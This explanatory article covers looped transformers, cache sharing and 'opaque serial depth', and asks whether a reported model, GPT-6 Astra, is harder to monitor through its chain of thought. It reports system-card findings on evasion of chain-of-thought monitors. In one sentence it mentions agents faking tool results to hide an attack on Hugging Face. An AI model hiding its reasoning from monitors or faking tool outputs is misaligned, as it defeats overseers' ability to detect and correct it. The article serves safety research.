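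Suppose a model runs 10 loops per token but has only 5 cache slots. Loops 1 to 5 write to slots 1 to 5. Loop 6 then writes to slot 1 again and replaces what loop 1 left there, loop 7 replaces the contents of slot 2, and so on. When the model has finished the first token, the slots contain this:

| Slot | First written by | Then overwritten by | What the next token reads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loop 1 | loop 6 | loop 6, during its own loop 1 |
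| 2 | loop 2 | loop 7 | loop 7, during its own loop 2 |
| 3 | loop 3 | loop 8 | loop 8, during its own loop 3 |
| 4 | loop 4 | loop 9 | loop 9, during its own loop 4 |
| 5 | loop 5 | loop 10 | loop 10, during its own loop 5 |

The second token starts its loop 1 by reading slot 1. With separate caches it would find the first token's loop 1 there, but now it finds loop 6. It can build on that result through five more loops and leave a new result in slot 1, where the third token's loop 1 will read it. The chain drops back five loops at each new token and then climbs again:

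$$\text{longest unwritten chain} = 10 + 5\,(T-1) \text{ loops}$$

After 1,000 tokens this comes to 5,005 loops, although no token gets more than 10. The chain runs through the cache, so the written tokens could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat this variant as a very large increase in depth that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and ordinary looping as a smaller increase.

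The link exists only when the model finishes one token before it starts the next. If it processes a whole prompt in parallel, every position completes loop 1 before any position reaches loop 6, so slot 1 contains no deeper state to read. A model trained in parallel would therefore first receive these deeper states when it generates text. It may not have learned to use them, though reinforcement learning could teach it to.

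### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical in early September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's coming model improved performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of the model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who ran the filler-token tests, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

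Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and others that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

If OpenAI counts depth the way Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, the statement rules out a model that feeds hidden states back at every token or shares its cache as in the Huginn option, because such a model would be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4 over a long text. The statement would also rule out running most of a large model dozens of times per token. It doesn't limit the number of loops directly, because a block of 4 layers could run 25 times and add only 100 layers. The forum post's guess of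 three to four loops is only an inference from Pachocki's wording.

Pachocki didn't say whether the figure covers one token or a whole generated text, or what later tokens can read from the cache. If it covers only one token, cache sharing remains possible. But his statement would be badly misleading if Astra had a shared cache, and no public evidence suggests that it does.

Greenblatt objected that the depth might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now and could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer's depth can't be adjusted this way, because adding layers means training a different model, and a deeper model is slower and more expensive to train. A looped model can be trained mostly with few loops and may then work with more, as Huginn did. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth with little extra training, and whether Astra's unwritten reasoning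 was a jump above the trend.

GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced and still fit the statement. Astra's lead on chains of silent arithmetic is larger than that, but better use of the same layers could explain the rest.

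In its September 3 system card, a safety report on the model, OpenAI says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths. According to the news site Forkast, a score for how well the model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

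In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when instructed to. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

It is still unclear whether the architecture caused the drop. Pachocki had said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. A model that can control its chain of thought better can leave things out of it, however deep the model is. Sheffield and colleagues also call the cause unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with added depth contributing a lot.

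Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping poses a special problem. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, as adding ordinary layers or moving to a larger model does, and a model that computes more per token may need to write less. The forum post's author partly agrees and sees no more reason to worry about a looped model than about an ordinary one with the same maximum depth. The remaining worry is that developers can increase a looped model's depth much more easily.

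Pachocki promised more details about the architecture, but when Sheffield and colleagues published their paper in November, they still had only the press reports and his statement. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how a company could disclose more without publishing its design. Outside evaluators would verify the opaque serial depth of all the company's models near the frontier, including internal ones, partly by interviewing employees. They would also check the greatest depth in regular use and whether models exchange hidden states. These checks would answer most of the questions about the cache, but to learn how far the number of loops can be raised, evaluators would also have to run the model with more loops.

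### Whether a limit of hundreds of layers reassures

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection. Irving expected OpenAI to argue that its model's reasoning is safe to monitor because the model still emits a token every so often and only a shallow circuit runs in between. But experts in circuit complexity had told Irving that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low, and Irving called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The forum post interprets this as hundreds of layers, since existing models already take far more than a hundred elementary steps per token.

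The path-finding problem from the debate about continuous thoughts supports Irving. For a network of 131,072 nodes, a circuit can start with a table of which nodes link directly to which. Each round combines the table with itself, which doubles the length of the paths it covers, so 17 rounds cover the whole network. Each round takes about 18 steps, so the circuit is about 306 steps deep. The 64-layer model has a depth of 5,504, though the two counts use slightly different gates. However, the circuit is very wide, needing roughly $10^{17}$ operations, and training would have to find something like it.

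The theorems about what transformers can't do in one pass don't help here, because they concern very long inputs and set no limit on what a hundred layers can do with a prompt of ordinary length.

The objection applies to ordinary transformers as well as looped ones. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that current frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. If a depth limit in the hundreds doesn't meaningfully constrain a model, a limit of 100 can't constrain it much more. In that case, monitoring has worked so far more because of how models were trained than because of their limited depth.

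The forum post calls Irving's general point plausible but argues that the exact number matters. The example is an AI agent that fakes the results of its own software tools to hide what it is doing, as agents did when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The post suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to work out a robust version of this plan without writing, but that 10 or 20 times might be. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured how many layers such a plan takes.

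The researcher Fabien Roger proposed a much looser standard, which counts a model as reasoning mainly in text if no unwritten path is longer than 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimates that a GPT-3 forward pass takes about 400, so a model could run 250 such passes between tokens and still qualify. Irving's objection is strongest against a threshold this high.

Sheffield and colleagues use depth for the more modest purpose of detecting large changes, which is possible even if nobody knows which depth is safe. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they project that ordinary scaling would double the depth only every three to four years. Even two loops would therefore equal several years of growth at once, and latent feedback over a long text would multiply the depth by thousands.

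Opaque serial depth doesn't change when a model learns to use its existing layers better. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in current transformers contribute very little, so models have room to improve in this way. Ashuach and colleagues greatly lengthened their models' unwritten chains by changing only the training, which left opaque serial depth unchanged.
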